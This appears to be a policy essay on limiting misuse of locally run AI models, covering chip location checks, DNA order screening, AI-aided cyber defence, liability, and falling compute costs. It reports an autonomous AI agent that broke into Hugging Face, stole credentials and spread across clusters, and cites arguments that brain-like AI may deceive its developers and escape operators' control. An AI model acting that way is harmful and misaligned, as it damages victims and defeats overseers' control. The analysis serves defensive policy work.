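The chip proposal closest to becoming law is a location check, meant to catch smuggling by showing whether an exported AI chip is still where the buyer said it would be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

One kind of check relies on the travel time of a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

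greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company exports a chip to Singapore. If a server there sends the chip a request and gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is less than 300 km away and cannot be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 km away, or it could be in Singapore behind a slow connection, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip has not moved, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the key the chip uses to sign its replies and has a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

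Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only timing and physical inspections were secure enough. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as inspections did. Nobody knows the true scale of smuggling, but because the result held in every scenario, it depends less on a correct estimate of that scale. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, software alone could do the timing fairly cheaply.

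The United States does not yet require such checks. Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The tool is optional, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

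The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported high-performance AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. In mid-November Congress was still considering it for the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. One option is "periodic" audits, which Rehman thinks would give owners time to move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived.

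The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Even a working location check would not stop a chip from running a model. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. A chip's location also reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year, under which advanced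 chips would need a licence to operate.

A different control would limit how many chips can work together. Chips in a cluster exchange data over very fast links, and a manufacturer could set each chip to use those links only with a fixed group, such as the eight in its own server. Training a large model across thousands of chips would then be extremely slow. Nvidia's A800, made for China after the US restrictions of 2022, had links two-thirds as fast as the A100's, but it did not restrict which chips could connect. No manufacturer appears to sell chips with such a restriction.

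A limit of eight chips would hinder training and large-scale use much more than it would hinder running a single copy, because one server can apparently hold even Kimi K3. The limit would slow a state that wanted to run many thousands of agents but barely affect a gang with one machine.

Neither control suits personal computers. A laptop normally has no other chips to link with, and it cannot answer a timing message when it runs a model offline. Manufacturers could add a software check to machines they have already sold, but owners could refuse the update. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would not apply to a card bought in the United States.

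### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs genetic material. One way to get it is to order it from a company that makes synthetic DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This works equally well whether the customer's advice came from a hosted model, a model on a laptop or a textbook.

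For years, screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that will be in full force in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

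- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The machines they sell must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

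The policy's main weakness is that it depends on federal funding, so a company, private laboratory or individual who pays for their own DNA can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a Science report in which experts pointed out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but was unsure NIST would get the money to do its part.

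Congress could extend screening to private buyers. A Senate bill from Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and take part in a system for detecting orders split between companies. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter backing mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Those manufacturers have a commercial reason to want the rule to cover everyone, because careful firms now compete with firms that skip the checks.

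Attackers could also order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. That incentive would be much stronger if the rule covered all American buyers.

The screening software has done well in tests. AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested fragments of such sequences on four screening programs recently patched to catch rewritten proteins. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. This partly answers Esvelt's worry about fragments, though the result does not cover those shorter than 50 nucleotides.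 The test also measured only the software, and a supplier can still fail to use it or wrongly approve an order it flagged.

The share of suppliers that screen orders matters as much as how accurately they screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid screening entirely. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that make it hard for attackers to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

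Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as a way to help DNA suppliers. An attacker with an open design tool could leave the watermark out, so it would probably serve mainly to confirm where honest customers' designs came from.

### Defending with the same models

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and over a weekend the intruder stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion.

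After the intrusion, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how staff first tried leading hosted models, whose filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

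GLM-5.2 helped to investigate this attack but did not block it. Hugging Face also had to fix the vulnerability, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model without filters, but weaker evidence for Delangue's claim that such systems can stop millions more attacks. Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, objected that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

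Hugging Face was also better prepared than most victims because it had AI engineers and enough hardware to run GLM-5.2. It advises other companies to choose and test a model before they need one. A small hospital could not do that alone, but a security firm could keep a model ready for many clients.

The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. The Next Web reported that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious models or stolen API keys could now download GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails and fraud scripts (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

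Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code, so a small software maker can check its own programs without sending them to anyone. But maintainers already face a backlog of reported flaws, and AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up within months. Spending on repairing flaws and installing updates would therefore probably do more good than spending on finding more flaws.

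Companies can also make an intrusion harder to complete. Open-weight models can still stall in long attacks, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulation. Dividing a network into separate parts and using passwords that expire quickly add steps to an attack, and good alerts give staff time to intervene. Hugging Face has since tightened its cluster controls and set serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. These measures will give defenders less time as models get better at long attacks.

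Fraud has no software flaw to repair, but banks can hold unusual transfers for a day, and a finance department can phone a known number before it pays a new account. Both measures work regardless of which model wrote the message or cloned the voice. They delay legitimate payments, though, and a persuasive scammer can coach a victim through a bank's warnings.

### Punishment and liability

Fraud, breaking into computers and making biological weapons are crimes whichever tools people use. Local AI changes the chance of catching them. Deterrence depends roughly on:

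expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty

Suppose police catch one scammer in ten and courts impose five years in prison, so the expected penalty is six months. If police caught only one in fifty because they no longer had provider records, courts would have to impose 25 years to keep the same deterrent. Longer sentences would do nothing about criminals in countries that will not extradite them, or about hostile states.

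The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to trace an attack to a particular model. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could list thousands of the intruders' actions but did not know which model was behind them, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, so there was a company to question. If a gang had run the agents on a private cluster, investigators might still not know which model was used.

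Police can sometimes investigate a crime without identifying the AI model used. A scammer has to receive money, and a ransomware gang has to negotiate, so both leave evidence that has nothing to do with AI. Biological attacks are harder to trace, because investigators may first have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to trace such an attack as a deterrent in itself. That ability would not deter an attacker who did not care about getting caught.

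Victims can also sue. A company that serves an open-weight model has an address, assets and perhaps records, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to refuse obvious abuse. When the attacker runs the model at home, the developer is the only company left to sue. The victim would have to show which model the attacker used, that it made a difference, and that the developer was careless to publish it. This would be harder if another model could have given the same help or if someone else had removed the safeguards. Even a victim who won might struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer, such as one in Beijing.

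Lawmakers could make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness. That would help victims, but it could stop universities and small companies from publishing harmless models, because they cannot control what strangers do with a copy. A narrower rule could penalise developers who publish a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. Courts could check whether they tested it from the developer's records. Governments could also place more liability on software makers who leave known flaws open, since they are the ones who can fix them. In November 2026, a White House task force on AI made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America.

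### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Some attacks will get past all of these measures. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, argues that governments should prepare for them now, while the threats are still limited, and that preparation should add to controls on releases instead of replacing them. It proposes:

- public education about AI scams and deepfakes, and deeper training for people who run critical services
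- teams in national security, cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies that track AI misuse, with a national system for reporting incidents
- regular exercises that simulate misuse of open-weight models, including attacks that combine hacking with disinformation or biological threats
- tighter oversight of laboratory equipment, chemical precursors and sensitive biological data
- shared methods for assessing threats, through bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

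Oversight of equipment and precursors would apply the approach used in DNA screening to chemical weapons, which DNA suppliers cannot detect. Exercises could reveal, before a real attack, that a hospital cannot operate without its computers. The reporting system will probably be weaker at first because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Özcan and colleagues do not estimate what their proposals would cost or say which should come first.

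Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. That makes them easier to justify than measures that help only if someone misuses AI. But vaccines take time to develop and distribute, so they would limit an outbreak without preventing its first deaths.

The table compares these measures. The three hardware columns show each measure's reach when the attacker's model runs on that hardware, and the last three show its likely value against each kind of harm.

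| Measure | Phone | Workstation | Private cluster | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks in chips | None | Little | Some, if the law requires them | Little, except against large operations | Little | None |
| Limits on linking chips | None | Little | Some, against training and mass use | Some, against mass attacks | Little | Little |
| DNA screening | Full | Full | Full | None | High, with gaps for private buyers and old machines | None |
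| Faster patching and AI-aided defence | Full | Full | Full | High where staff can install fixes | None | Little |
| Bank holds and call-backs | Full | Full | Full | Little | None | High, at the cost of slower payments |
| Criminal law | Full, if police can find the user | Full, if police can find the user | Full, if police can find the owner | Some, but weak across borders | Some, but too late for the first victims | Some, because money leaves a trail |
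| Developer liability | Some | Some | Some | Little, because victims must identify the model | Little, for the same reason | Little, for the same reason |
| Training, exercises and emergency preparation | Full | Full | Full | Some | Some, mainly by limiting an outbreak | Some |

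## What if a new kind of AI needed far less computing power?

DNA screening, faster patching and bank holds work no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Account checks, cloud rules and chip controls work less well as capable AI needs less hardware. Three developments could weaken them further. Today's kind of model could continue to need less and less computing power, at roughly the current pace. Someone could discover a different algorithm that gives broad human-level ability on a single consumer chip. Or models could keep learning on the user's machine, so that the copy in use soon differs from the one the developer released. This could happen alongside either of the others.

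| Control | Today's models keep getting cheaper | Human-level AI on one consumer chip | Models keep learning on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and filters on hosted models | Hold for the newest capabilities, for months at a time | Fail | Hold only if the learning happens on the provider's servers |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Hold for large jobs | Fail | Identify renters, but not what their models have learned |
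| Laws triggered by training computation | Fail unless lawmakers keep lowering the threshold | Fail | Miss learning after release |
| Testing before release | Holds where developers do it | Fails once the method is public | Covers only the starting point |
| Controls on exported chips | Hold against mass use | Fail against a single copy | Hold against mass use |
| DNA screening, patching, bank holds | Hold | Hold, but against far more capable attackers | Hold |

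### How fast training gets cheaper

Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that estimated this computation falls by a factor of two to six each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the factor at about three, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Anyone trying to detect the training of a dangerous model therefore has to watch smaller and smaller amounts of hardware.

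A newer estimate is higher, at about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve that depends on:

slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test)

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI explains that researchers can compare this trend with the computation used in training to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more computing. The method reduces ability to a single number and relies on estimates of training computation that companies rarely confirm.

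In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer provided some confirmation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives data on the company's models going back to 2023. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had tended to assume. If outsiders also overestimated the computation used to train the recent models in Ho and colleagues' data, better software contributed even more than the sixfold figure suggests.

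Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers have safety duties. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above that threshold. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. If better methods cut the computing power needed sixfold a year, they would cancel out that tenfold reduction in about 15 months. At threefold a year, they would do so in about two years.

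The threshold may still catch the strongest models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10²⁶. If these outsider's guesses are right, the best public model of June was already close to the threshold.

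Rules could be based on a model's ability instead of the computation used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But later training can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5, 0.902 against 0.876, yet scored 149 against 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. A limit on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan therefore wants tests of finished models as well. These would stay useful as training needs less computing power, but only for developers who agree to them or are forced to accept them.

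### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Falling costs help both small and large developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

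Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that training a model that can write working exploits costs $1 billion with today's methods. The table shows what each developer's unchanged budget would be worth in today's terms.

| Developer | Budget | Now | After 2 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $1 billion | $1 billion | $36 billion | $280 trillion |
| Start-up | $30 million | $30 million | $1.1 billion | $8.4 trillion |
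| Individual | $10,000 | $10,000 | $360,000 | $2.8 billion |

The company can train such a model now, the start-up can in two years, and the individual can within seven. But the company's training run is always worth 100,000 times the individual's.

Real delays could be longer than the table shows if new methods work less well at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. The individual would then gain less than sixfold a year. Delays could also be shorter, because the table assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, everyone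 else skips training, and the wait can shrink to months.

The performance effect protects the public when a stronger model can block what a weaker one does. For example, a leading company's model can protect users by finding software flaws before an attacker's model does, if the company uses it that way and the fixes reach users in time. Anthropic attempted this with Project Glasswing.

The company's 100,000-fold advantage does not protect people when extra ability stops mattering, such as when a scam message is already as persuasive as it can be. It also doesn't help much when attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The advantage shrinks if the leaders pause for safety while everyone else keeps catching up.

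### The case for human-level AI on one chip

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much bigger change than a steady fall in cost. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never reach broad human-level ability, such as being able to found and run a billion-dollar company without help. Byrnes thinks a different algorithm will, and that one gaming card will be enough to train and run it. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

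Byrnes argues mainly from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units that start out largely untrained and learn from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans used brains built this way to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has yet worked out.

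The hardware estimate is also based on the brain. In an earlier essay, Byrnes estimated that brain cells exchange 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, and treated 10¹⁴ operations a second as a cautious upper limit for human-level AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Byrnes gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run human-level AI at no less than a fifth of human speed.

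At that upper limit, 30 years of human experience comes to about 10²³ operations:

10¹⁴ operations per second × 950 million seconds ≈ 10²³ operations

One RTX 4090 would need about 36 years to do this. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would require around 80 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips running at full speed, or fewer if the true requirement is lower. That is about a tenth of the number of chips covered by the November rule on data centres abroad, and the training would use about a thousandth of the computation that triggers the state laws.

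### Why others expect scale to stay decisive

Critics reply that someone would probably have found such a valuable idea by now, because neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but in 2025 compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years despite great rewards for solving it. Byrnes adds that many proofs are hard to find but look elegant in hindsight.

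A second reply is that researchers have already tried several alternatives to the design behind today's language models. Some match it, but none does much better, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Byrnes's supporters can answer that all these designs share a basic approach and may share its limits.

Memory is a bigger problem for Byrnes's hardware estimate than arithmetic is. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needed one 4-bit weight, a model of the brain would take 50,000 GB, over 1,500 times the memory of the largest gaming card. Reading one such weight for each of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second would take 5 to 50 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090. But one weight per connection may be far too many, since Kimi K3 has a thirty-sixth as many weights and stores more facts than any person could. Byrnes's estimate depends on human-level learning fitting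 into much less memory than the brain seems to use.

Finding a better algorithm may itself take large computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work, and uses a model in which:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

By this formula, a group with as many researchers as a leading company but a hundredth of its computing power would progress about an eighth as fast. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly, and the formula may not apply to that kind of work.

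The cortex is good evidence that an efficient general learning algorithm is possible, but weak evidence that anyone is close to finding it. The lack of visible progress is not very reassuring, though, because Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to surpassing people at nearly everything in two years or less.

### What would be left to control

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI from scratch. They would not need hosted models or rented machines, and rules on publishing weights would not cover the release that mattered most, a description of the method. Governments could try to forbid the research, and Pilz and colleagues accept that moratoria on specific research areas may become necessary, but Byrnes thinks regulators have almost no chance of policing people who share small experiments online.

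Secrecy would be the main control left. If one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm to itself, it could use the time before others caught up for testing. Byrnes thinks this would realistically gain months at best.

Data centre owners could still run vast numbers of copies while an individual ran one, but this would protect the public only if the owners could control those copies. Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be more prone than language models to deceiving its developers. If he is right, the largest operator could also pose the greatest danger.

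### Models that keep learning after release

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning as it works. A language model could do something similar by saving notes to use later or by repeatedly fine-tuning itself on its own results. Either would make pre-release tests much less informative, because a model that fails a test could work out the answer later.

Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's score for exploiting software by training it further, which suggests how much practice can add. If a model could organise that practice itself, a gang without Z.ai's expertise could leave it running for a month against copies of a target's software.

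Safeguards inside the weights would have the same problem. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, models trained without dangerous biological knowledge withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on it. A machine that reads 650 tokens a second would read that much text in just over five days, although training on it would take more computation.

Rules that depend on recognising a model would also stop working, because each copy would soon have its own weights and a scanner could not match it to a known file. The EU places duties on anyone who modifies a model significantly, but an owner might not notice that their copy had changed that much. After an attack, the developer could argue that the model had learned the harmful skill from its owner.

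Providers would keep more control if the learning took place on their servers. They could log what each customer's copy had learned, test it again and restore an earlier version. But a firm whose assistant had spent a year learning its business would lose far more in a shutdown like the one in June 2026, which would give it another reason to run its own copy.

People could also share what their copies of the AI had learned. Byrnes notes that digital minds, unlike human ones, could be copied and could merge what they learn separately. Anyone could then download the result of a month's practice by one group's copies, without the original developer taking part.
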